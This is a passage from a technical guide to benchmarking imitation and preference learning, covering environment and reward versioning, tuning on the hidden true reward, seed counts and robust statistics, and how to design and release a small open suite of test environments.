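Datasets can also differ in which version of a task they use. Gavenski and colleagues (2026) write that D4RL and Minari use v2 of these tasks, while IL-Datasets uses v4, which they call the newest. But Gymnasium 1.0.0 had already introduced v5, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, and the 2024 example code for IL-Datasets uses Walker2d-v3. The name of a collection is therefore not enough to identify the task version. Repeating work that used v2 or v3 also requires an extra package, because Gymnasium 1.2 moved those versions out of the main library.

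Meta-World's developers replaced its reward functions without clearly marking the change. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, re-ran three methods with the old rewards (V1) and the new ones (V2). These methods learn ten tasks at once from the true reward, and the table gives success rates in percent:

| Method | Published | Re-run with V1 | Re-run with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
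| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 17 points in the published figures. But Soft Modularization's published figure matches its re-run with V1 rewards, and when both methods use V2 rewards, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead. PaCo still scores 12 points below its published figure when re-run with V2 rewards, so the reward version does not explain every difference.

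The change also matters for preference learning, because a simulated teacher's error rate can depend on the scale of the reward. On the pick-place task, the reward per step is up to about 1,200 in V1 and at most 10 in V2.

*Meta-World+* works with Gymnasium and provides both sets of rewards, so new experiments can state which set they use. An earlier paper, *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), shows how to report such a change when no version label exists. It explains that its baselines differ from the original ones because the developers had rewritten the rewards, and it cites the exact code revision.

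### Obtaining the expert

A benchmark should include its expert, because changing the expert changes the scale of every normalised score. On HalfCheetah, the expert's return is 3,465 in the imitation library's results, 9,512 in Gavenski and colleagues' 2026 paper and 15,251 in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024).

Because the IL-Datasets expert is public, Gavenski and colleagues could run it and the learners from the same 10,000 starting states. A paper should still report raw returns next to normalised scores so that readers can convert the scores to another scale.

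### Tuning on the hidden reward

Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the experimenter chooses before training. Most researchers try several values and keep those that give the highest true return. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot et al., 2021) argues against this practice because users of imitation learning would be unable to measure the true return. With access to the reward, they could train on it directly and wouldn't need imitation.

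In extreme cases, tuning can supply all of a method's information about the reward. For example, a method could ignore all demonstrations and give the agent the same reward at every step, either +1 or −1, with the sign as its only hyperparameter. If the experimenter picks the sign with the higher true return, this method solves both EarlyTerm tasks without learning anything from feedback.

Tuning uses more information about the goal as the number of settings grows. Finding the best of 64 settings takes at least 63 comparisons between trained policies, each based on many episodes. A method that is reported to need only ten preference labels, but was tuned this way, has used far more information about the goal than those labels provide.

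The practice is easy to find. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) describes a search for the settings with the highest average reward. In *SynIL* (2026), the experimenters set one constant by hand to make the estimated reward correlate as closely as possible with the true reward.

The search in the 2024 comparison also evaluates each run at ten points during training, with ten episodes each time, and keeps the best result. This favours lucky evaluations. If a policy succeeds half the time throughout training, the best of its ten evaluations will show a 74% success rate on average. The experimenter should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

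Without the hidden reward, researchers can tune behavioural cloning using its error on held-out demonstrations, and a reward model using held-out preference labels. In experiments with more than 10,000 agents on nine environments, Hussenot and colleagues found that imitation methods are sensitive to their settings, but that substitutes for the reward often select good enough ones. *RACE* (2026) proposes a way to choose among saved versions of a robot policy without running them. Researchers can also tune on a few tasks with known rewards, freeze the settings, and report results only on other tasks.

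*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards* reports results both for models selected using the true reward ("oracle" selection) and for models selected without it ("blind" selection). Reporting both is the most informative format because the gap between the results shows how much the method depends on information it would lack in practice.

### How many settings each method may try

The tuning budget also has to be equal. A new method that gets 100 trials will often beat a baseline that runs with its default settings, even if the two are equally good. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) handles this by estimating the score each method would reach after a fixed number of random trials. If $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ are the scores of $n$ random settings, the expected best of $k$ trials is

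$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

Suppose four settings of method A score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, while method B scores 0.6 with any setting. With one random trial, A's expected score is 0.53, so B is better. With two trials, A's expected best score rises to 0.67, which is higher than B's. If a paper reports only A's best score, 0.9, readers who can run only one trial can't tell that B is the better choice for them.

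### Why AIRL's failure on Ant does not refute the original paper

AIRL's return on Ant was −110 ± 37 (95% confidence interval), so unlucky seeds probably don't explain the low score. The original AIRL paper reported good results on Ant, but Gleave and colleagues point out that it used a custom version. They describe their own as the standard Gym task, but it is the seals version, which adds the robot's position to the observation and never ends an episode early. The two papers therefore used different robots or rules, as well as different code and settings.

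Other evidence suggests that AIRL's reward formula can work on Ant. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found that, after they corrected for termination bias, it did best of the formulas they compared on every task with demonstrations from trained agents, including Ant-v2. The policy term in AIRL's classifier, however, hurt performance in their experiments, mainly when the policy was trained with SAC.

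Running both implementations on both versions of Ant would help separate the explanations. If the library's AIRL fails on the original Ant, where the original code succeeds, the problem is in the library's code or settings. If both implementations succeed there and fail on the seals version, the environment is the better explanation. Until someone runs this test, the 2022 result is good evidence about one implementation on one task, and a reason not to use that implementation as the only AIRL baseline.

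Similar caution applies to DAgger's result on Hopper. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may not perform well there, since its inventors did not test it on that task. But cloning from the same kind of expert reached 0.86, so a problem with the settings or the code is at least as plausible. Beating this DAgger baseline on Hopper is therefore weak evidence for a new method.

### Half a million agents

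To find out which details matter, Orsini and colleagues built one adjustable program that covers most variants of GAIL and AIRL, and used it to train more than 500,000 agents. They used five simulated walkers and runners and three tasks for a robot hand. Two of the hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had both human and synthetic demonstrations, which were counted separately to make ten tasks in total. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every twentieth step.

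The main experiment trained more than 250,000 agents, each with random values for 43 settings. The main measure of a particular choice was the 95th percentile of scores among agents that used it, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 13 random combinations of the other settings. Each score is the true return averaged over all of training, so it favours methods that learn quickly.

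Several of the choices that mattered would look like minor details in a paper:

- **Scaling the observations.** Rescaling each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often changed results more than the choice of reward formula or policy-training algorithm did. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others.
- **Reusing old experience.** Algorithms that learn from stored experience needed far fewer environment steps than PPO.
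- **Restraining the classifier.** Techniques that stop the classifier from overfitting made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, but helped on harder tasks. Standard techniques such as dropout worked about as well as most of those designed for adversarial training.
- **The classifier's learning rate.** Without such a technique, the best rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. An experiment that holds the rate fixed could therefore exaggerate the benefit of restraining the classifier.

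Starting from a cloned policy gained very little, because the untrained classifier and value network quickly ruined it.

Some conclusions changed when the demonstrations came from people. AIRL's reward formula was best with synthetic demonstrations, but $-\log(1-D)$ was best with human ones. Including the expert's actions in the classifier's input usually helped with synthetic data and hurt with human data. Smaller classifiers with stronger regularization also worked better with human data.

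The set-up may explain part of this. People could stop when they considered the task finished, but the agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it could not match the recordings exactly. With an ideal classifier, AIRL's formula gives an unbounded penalty for visiting any state the expert never visits. The penalty under $-\log(1-D)$ is bounded, so it should be less severe when an exact match is impossible.

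Orsini and colleagues conclude that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, though they concede that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. Still, their results show that the source of the demonstrations can change which method looks best, so a paper that tests only on synthetic demonstrations shouldn't claim to have found the best method for learning from people. They also scored every agent by the true reward, so the study describes what careful tuning can achieve, and a user without that reward may do worse.

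### Training seeds and test episodes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". Training results vary with the initial network weights, the order of the data and the agent's exploration, and runs with the same seed may still differ on a GPU.

Testing one policy many times does not replace training several. Suppose that policies from different training runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that episodes of the same policy differ with a standard deviation of 0.3. With $n$ training runs and $m$ test episodes each, the standard error is

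$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{n} + \frac{0.3^2}{nm}}.$$

Five training runs tested on 50 episodes each, as in the imitation library's benchmark, give a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.20 for one run tested on 10,000 episodes. Testing from 10,000 starting states, as Gavenski and colleagues do, measures a finished policy very precisely but does not show how well the method would do in another training run.

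Two methods can differ even if their intervals overlap. On Ant, GAIL's return is 2,126 ± 119 and BC's is 1,953 ± 123, so the intervals overlap. But if the runs are independent, the difference is 173 ± 142, which excludes zero. Four methods on five tasks allow 30 such comparisons, though, and at the 95% level one or two would look significant even if all the methods were equal. The Bonferroni correction, one of the remedies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the permitted error rate of 5% by 30. By that standard, GAIL's lead on Ant is not significant.

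### Ten scores, one number and an interval

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend combining scores with the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. Suppose a method has these ten normalised scores:

| Task | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 |
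|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.90 |

A quarter of ten is 2.5, so the experimenter has to choose a rounding rule and state it. Dropping two scores from each end leaves 0.50, 0.60 and four scores of 0.90, which average 0.78. The ordinary mean is 0.80, but it would fall to 0.71 if the lucky run had scored 1.00 instead of 1.90, whereas the IQM would stay the same. The median is 0.90 and would not change even if the four worst runs had scored zero.

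A bootstrap interval estimates how much the IQM might change with new runs. The program draws five scores from task A and five from task B, with replacement, so some scores can repeat and others can be left out. It calculates the IQM of these ten scores and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting IQMs. This is called a stratified bootstrap because it samples each task separately, which keeps each task's share of the runs the same.

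In this example only task B can vary, so there are 3,125 equally likely draws, and counting them gives an interval from 0.63 to 1.07. The upper end is high because the lucky run appears three or more times in about 6% of the draws. Even a robust average can't make up for so few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals work well with ten runs on each of 26 Atari games but are too narrow with three. Their free library, rliable, computes these intervals.

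The IQM has a weakness that matters in small benchmarks. The next table gives estimates of three summaries of the imitation library's results, assuming that each of the five seeds scored its task's average. The optimality gap, also from Agarwal and colleagues, is the average shortfall below a score of 1, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
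| BC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| DAgger | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.34 |

DAgger has the highest IQM because its five failed runs on Hopper are only a fifth of all runs, so they fall within the lowest quarter, which the IQM drops. In a benchmark of 26 games, failing one would hardly matter, but a user who wants to control a hopping robot needs to know that DAgger failed on Hopper. A benchmark with fewer than about ten tasks should report every task's score first and treat any single summary as secondary.

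### What to publish and whether it still runs

Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the score of every run so that others can calculate whatever summary they prefer. A complete release would also include the exact software versions, the demonstrations or labels, the expert's weights, the settings tried for each method, the rule for choosing among them, and the number of environment steps and amount of labelling time used. The best check is for someone outside the team to repeat one result from these files, as a newcomer did in rebuilding the physical set-up of *VLA-REPLICA*.

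The settings used to produce the imitation library's results are in the benchmarking folder of version 0.3.2. The library was well maintained in 2022, when automated tests covered 98% of its code and the developers had accepted 103 changes in six months. Those figures don't show whether it is still maintained in 2026, so new users should check the date of the latest release.

The package page for seals, HumanCompatibleAI's *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, offers a one-line installation and example code that imports Gymnasium. But the package's last recorded change, on 19 September 2023, predates Gymnasium 1.0, and an installation can finish without errors and still fail when the user creates a task.

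The safest approach is to install both packages in a separate software environment with a Gymnasium release from 2023, create one task, and train BC on HalfCheetah with five seeds. With the original settings and demonstrations, the average return should be near the library's published figure of 3,446. If it is, the user should save the full list of installed versions before starting new experiments.

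## Building a small open collection of environments

A laboratory may find that no existing suite tests the ability it cares about. Programming a new environment is fairly easy, but it takes more care to make one that gives meaningful scores and that other researchers can still run in a few years.

### Isolation, parsimony and coverage

Freire and colleagues followed three rules when they designed their diagnostic tasks. Isolation means that each task tests one ability or one common fault, so a low score shows what needs fixing. Parsimony means that each task is as simple as possible, so that many kinds of algorithm can run on it and the experimenter can do enough runs for a reliable average. Coverage means that the tasks together test a wide range of abilities. Leike and colleagues organised their gridworlds similarly, with separate problems for side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration,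 among others.

Tasks that each test one ability miss faults that appear only when two difficulties occur together. Ten abilities form 45 pairs, so adding one task for each pair would take 4,050 more runs with six algorithms and 15 seeds. A builder can usually include only a few likely pairs, such as rare rewards with irrelevant inputs.

Parsimony conflicts with coverage when a task is meant to test how well an algorithm copes with scale. Testing whether it can handle many inputs, for example, requires a task with many inputs. Freire and colleagues allow heavier computation in such cases, but their LargestSum task still has only 50 inputs, far fewer than a camera image.

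Simplifying a task can also create a shortcut that lets an agent avoid the skill the task is meant to isolate. In Branching, for example, the same action is correct at every fork, which keeps the rules short but lets an agent succeed without exploring.

In a small collection, isolating one difficulty per task should usually take priority over broad coverage. Later contributors can add missing tasks, but splitting a task that mixes several difficulties makes its old scores useless.

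### Rules for the code

Each environment should use a standard interface so that existing algorithms can run on it unchanged. Gymnasium is the obvious choice. Each task should have a version number in its name from the first release, as in seals/CartPole-v0.

A grid world needs little beyond Python, Gymnasium and an array library, and each additional package adds the risk that it will change or disappear.

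A single seed should determine the layout, the starting position and any noise. The simulated teacher needs its own random number generator. If it shares one with the environment, requesting one more label changes every later episode, and methods with different label budgets are no longer tested from the same starts.

HumanCompatibleAI runs automated tests and type checks on seals, and non-trivial changes must pass them before they are merged. The most useful tests for an environment check that the same seed gives the same episode, that every episode has the right length, and that the optimal policy earns the return the designer calculated. Generating the published description from the code is also worthwhile, because copying it by hand can introduce errors, as it did for four of the DERAIL tasks.

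An open licence should cover the data as well as the code. Demonstrations should come with the scripts that made them, so that others can produce more or correct mistakes.

### A worked example: the red goal or the left goal?

The task below is an illustration and isn't part of any released suite. It tests whether a learner can distinguish what an expert wants from where the expert happens to go. In the demonstrations, the red goal is always on the left and the blue goal is on the right. In the test variant, they swap sides.

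| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| State | The agent's square on a grid of five columns and three rows, and the side of the red goal (30 states) |
| Start | Middle column, random row |
| Observation | $x$ from −2 to 2, $y$ from −1 to 1, and $s$, which is −1 if red is on the left and 1 if it is on the right |
| Goals | Red at $(2s, 0)$, blue at $(-2s, 0)$ |
| Actions | Up, down, left, right or stay; walls block movement |
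| Horizon | Always 10 steps |
| Reward | 1 for each step that ends on the red goal, otherwise 0 |
| Expert | Moves to the middle row, then to the red goal, and stays there |
| Simulated teacher | Prefers the episode with the larger sum of rewards, calls equal sums a tie, and gives the wrong answer to 0% or 10% of the other pairs |

The observation contains everything needed to calculate the reward, as in the renovated environments of Gleave and colleagues. Reaching a goal doesn't end the episode, so episode length gives no information about the reward.

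From the middle row the expert reaches the red goal in two moves and collects 9 points. From the other two rows it needs three moves and collects 8. Its average return is therefore $(9+8+8)/3 = 8.33$. A random policy averages 0.41, which follows from the probabilities of its moves. A policy that learned "go left" ends up on the blue goal in the test variant and collects nothing, so its normalised score there is

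$$\frac{0-0.41}{8.33-0.41} = -0.05.$$

| Policy | Score with red on the left | Score with red on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Go to red | 1 | 1 |
| Go left | 1 | −0.05 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrations fit both goals equally well. A method that guessed "red" in half its runs and "left" in the other half would average 0.47, although no single run would score near that. This is another reason to publish the score of every run.

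Even the numbers in the observation can influence the guess. For example, a linear policy scores each action with a weighted sum of the observation entries plus a constant. All the weights and constants start at zero. Since $s$ is −1 in every demonstration, each training update changes an action's weight on $s$ and its constant by equal and opposite amounts. In the test variant $s$ is 1, so the two cancel. At the central square, where $x$ and $y$ are zero, the policy then chooses all five actions equally often.

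If the designer had written 0 for left and 1 for right, the weight on $s$ would have stayed at zero, and the policy would have gone left in both variants. The effect would be less clear-cut in neural networks because they start from random weights, but a designer should try both codes before attributing a low score to the algorithm.

### Feedback that separates the two goals

More demonstrations with red on the left don't help. The expert always takes the same route from a given square, so only three different recordings exist. Comparisons in that layout don't help either, because more time on the red goal is also more time on the left one.

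If the teacher makes no errors, one comparison with red on the right is enough to distinguish a reward for red from a reward for the left goal. Suppose both clips start in the middle row, and the agent goes to red in one and to blue in the other. Under a reward for red, the clips earn 9 and 0, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of more than 0.999 that the teacher prefers the red clip. Under a reward for the left goal, that probability is less than 0.001.

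If the teacher errs 10% of the time and the learner starts undecided, one label in favour of the red clip raises the probability of "red" to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. A single demonstration with red on the right would serve the same purpose. Neither kind of feedback distinguishes "go to red" from "go to the goal that isn't blue". Telling those apart would require a third colour.

The learner also has to see informative clips. If DRLHP's policy always goes left, every comparison in the swapped layout is a tie, as happens on Branching when no episode reaches the goal. The benchmark should supply a stored pair of clips and report scores with and without it. The score with the pair measures whether the method can use the information. The score without it reflects the method's guess, so it shouldn't count towards a ranking.

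### What 900 runs cost

Testing 6 algorithms on 10 tasks, with 15 seeds each, takes 900 training runs. At five minutes per run on one processor core, the runs take 75 core-hours, which a 16-core computer could finish in under five hours.

Five minutes is an assumption, but measurements on a similar task suggest it is reasonable. In *NAVIX*, Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues (2024) timed an ordinary agent in an empty room of MiniGrid, a popular suite of grid worlds. A million training steps took 240 or 318 seconds (the paper gives both figures), so the 500,000 steps that Freire and colleagues used would take less than three minutes. The agent trained on 16 copies of the room at once, probably on several cores, so a builder should time one run before planning the rest.

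Testing the finished policies in a swapped layout takes almost no compute, because it needs no new training. Each extra baseline or control adds 150 runs, or 12.5 core-hours. Tuning takes the most compute. Trying 20 settings per algorithm on every task, with three seeds each, would take 3,600 runs, or 300 core-hours. Tuning on two tasks and then freezing the settings would reduce this to 60 core-hours.

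### Environments compiled for GPUs

An ordinary environment runs on the CPU while the neural network may train on a GPU, so the program has to keep passing data between them. JAX is a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and similar chips. If both the environment and the learning algorithm use JAX, all of training can stay on the GPU, and thousands of training runs can proceed in parallel.

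NAVIX is a JAX version of MiniGrid. Its environments alone ran over 45 times faster on average than the originals, mostly because the GPU handles many copies in one batch. On the test machine, MiniGrid could not run more than 16 copies in parallel, whereas NAVIX ran more than two million. In another test, 2,048 agents trained for a million steps each in 49 seconds on one data-centre GPU.

The claimed speed-up of 200,000 times is too high. Dividing 2,048 million steps by 49 seconds gives 42 million steps per second, but Pignatelli and colleagues report 669 million. The extra factor of 16 is the number of environment copies per agent, which they did not apply when calculating the original suite's speed. If both speeds are calculated the same way, the speed-up is still 10,000 to 13,000 times.

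For a small collection, the main benefit of training on a GPU would be more seeds. The 900 runs form 60 groups of 15 that differ only in their seed. If a GPU trained each group in a minute, the experiment would take an hour, and using 100 seeds per group might take little longer. A fault that affects 5% of runs would be missed 46% of the time with 15 seeds, but less than 1% of the time with 100.

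Most of this benefit disappears if only the environment uses JAX. If simulation takes one minute of a five-minute run, making it 45 times faster saves 59 seconds.

JAX also makes environments harder to write, because it restricts ordinary loops and if-statements. In NAVIX, each step needs the previous state and a random key as inputs, so a program written for Gymnasium won't run on it unchanged. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) note in *XLand-MiniGrid* that each JAX suite has its own interface. Their suite combines MiniGrid's look with rules that can change from task to task, and it later supplied the environment for *XLand-100B* (2024), a large multi-task dataset. XLand-MiniGrid slows down with larger grids and more rules, and the gain from adding parallel copies starts to level off at about 8,000 per GPU.

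A rewritten task may differ from the original. In MiniGrid, the reward for reaching the goal shrinks as time passes, while NAVIX always gives 1. An agent that arrives halfway through the time limit earns 0.55 in MiniGrid and 1 in NAVIX, so returns in the two are not comparable, even though Pignatelli and colleagues present NAVIX as a drop-in replacement. They had a good reason for the change, since a time-dependent reward can't be calculated from the agent's position alone. Users can also choose to have the episode continue after the agent reaches the goal, which a benchmark for reward learning would normally need.

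Plain Python is the sensible choice for the first release of a ten-task collection. Tasks that need many seeds can get a JAX version later, with a test that both versions respond identically to the same actions.

### Starting from the optimal solution

The red-and-blue task has only 30 states, few enough for a program to calculate the best policy. This is impractical in most tasks with continuous movement, so a score of 1 there only means that the learned policy matches the available expert.

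Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, reverse the usual order. The designer first chooses what the lowest possible cost from each state should be, and then derives rules of movement that make it so. In the simplest case, the state is a number $s$, the action is a number $a$, the next state is $f(s) + ga$, and each step costs $Qs^2 + Ra^2$. If the designer wants the lowest total cost from $s$ to be $Ps^2$, one suitable choice is

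$$f(s) = s\sqrt{(P-Q)\left(\frac{1}{P}+\frac{g^2}{R}\right)}.$$

With $P = 2$ and the other constants equal to 1, $f(s)$ is $1.22s$, so the state drifts away from zero unless the agent acts. The best action is $-0.82s$, which brings the state to $0.41s$. The costs of the current state, the action and everything afterwards add up to $(1 + 0.667 + 0.333)s^2 = 2s^2$, as intended. A learner that pushes slightly too hard, with $a = -s$, has a total cost of $2.11s^2$, about 5% above the minimum.

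In more dimensions, the formula includes a rotation that the designer can vary from state to state. This makes the movement complicated without changing the lowest cost.

Ouerdane and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning algorithms on such tasks. On a simulated arm, TD3 came closest to the optimum when the starting positions were random, and PPO came closest when the start was fixed. PPO also did best on vehicles that respond to commands with a delay. Because the optimum was known, the researchers could tell that PPO's result on the vehicles was close to the best possible.

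These experiments cover only ordinary reinforcement learning. For imitation and preference learning, the same construction could provide a perfect expert, an error-free teacher and an exact upper reference, which would make it attractive for a continuous task like Parabola. Its main weakness is that its rules of movement come from a formula and may not resemble those of any real machine. Ouerdane and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show that a method is ready for deployment.

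If an open collection publishes both a generator and its seeds, a developer can work out the hidden solution. For one type of task, Ouerdane and colleagues recommend keeping the final evaluation seeds private. An open collection could publish the generator with practice seeds and release each set of evaluation seeds after the results are in.

### Levels with adjustable settings

In BabyAI, an agent receives a written mission, such as picking up a blue key, and carries it out in a small grid of rooms. The original program places the objects first and then picks a mission to suit them, so a level meant to test unlocking doors sometimes requires no unlocking. In BabyAI-XGen, McCallum and colleagues choose the mission first and build the scene around it.

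When creating the environment, the user passes Gymnasium the settings that control the size and number of rooms, the number of objects, whether some objects resemble the goal, whether doors need unlocking, and which combinations of colour and shape may appear. Without such settings, earlier researchers had to generate many levels and discard the unsuitable ones, which becomes slow with more than one or two conditions.

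A planning program supplies the demonstrations. To make flawed ones, McCallum and colleagues replace planned actions with random ones, with a probability of 50% or 75%, and let the planner recover from any mistakes. The planner doesn't always find the shortest route, so its path length isn't a reliable optimum. One learner finished a mission in 69% of the planner's steps.

The flawed demonstrations were useful when combined with automatic feedback on the agent's actions, which a benchmark with only perfect demonstrations could not have shown. Policies trained only on the planner's routes succeeded in 17% of missions with unseen combinations of colour and shape. Adding flawed demonstrations lowered this to 15%, but adding them together with the feedback raised it to between 68% and 72%.

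The red-and-blue task could also have an adjustable setting, the share of demonstrations with red on the left. At 100% the recordings can't settle the question, and at 95% one recording in 20 can. The program should fix the exact number of demonstrations with red on the left, because if it drew each of 20 independently at 95%, there would be a 36% chance that all of them had red on the left. Plotting the test score against this share would show how much evidence each method needs.

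### Do small tasks mislead about large models?

Nikulin and colleagues argue that simple environments are convenient for theory but can't show an algorithm's limits or how it behaves at scale. McCallum and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their results, which come from a fairly small network trained from scratch, may not hold for large pretrained models. For example, a large pretrained model may already know what a key is for, so a method that helps a small network learn this may not improve the larger model.

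The same objection applies to the red-and-blue task. A network trained from scratch has no prior information that colour matters more than position. A large model might pick red because people often identify goals by colour, and its test score would then rise from −0.05 to 1 without any improvement in the learning algorithm. The benchmark's code might also have been in its training data.

However, some failures don't depend on model size. If red is always on the left, the demonstrations are consistent with both goals whatever network is trained on them, and a larger model can only guess better. On LIBERO, some much larger robot policies similarly ignored the written instruction because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. A small grid can show that such a failure is possible and which feedback prevents it, but not how often a particular large model will fail.

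Simple graphics don't necessarily make a task easy, either. The baselines that Nikulin and colleagues tested left much room for improvement even on their less varied tasks. McCallum and colleagues report that BabyAI has about the same difficulty rating as a more realistic 3D environment in two benchmarks for language-model agents. Those ratings date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

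The objection seems right about ranking methods but much weaker when applied to finding faults. A failure on a small task is a good reason to look for a bug or missing information, whatever the method's eventual use. But an algorithm that does best with small networks may not do best with large ones, and the small-network result is poor evidence that it will. A builder who wants to support that claim should repeat the task with larger grids, more rules and bigger networks, and check whether the ranking changes. XLand-MiniGrid suits this test because it comes with millions of ready-made tasks at four levels of variety and the script that generated them.

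### A release checklist

1. For each task, write one sentence that states the ability or fault it tests, and describe a plausible wrong policy that should fail.
2. Calculate the returns of the optimal policy, a random policy and the wrong policy, and include all three in the automated tests.
3. Publish the states, observations, actions, horizon and reward in a table generated from the code.
4. Run the leak audit and the zero-reward control, and publish the results with the task.
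5. Check that the same seed produces the same episodes on two different computers.
6. Register every task and test variant with Gymnasium under a versioned name, and raise the number whenever behaviour changes.
7. List the exact versions of all dependencies, and schedule the tests to run every month on a fresh installation, even when nobody is working on the code.
8. Release the demonstrations and labels with the expert, the scripts and the seeds that produced them. State whether they contain enough information to solve each test variant.
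9. Put an open licence on both the code and the data.
10. Publish the score of every baseline run, with its settings and running time.
11. Ask someone outside the team to install the collection, reproduce one score and add a small task using only the documentation.
12. Name a maintainer, and say how long that person expects to answer bug reports.
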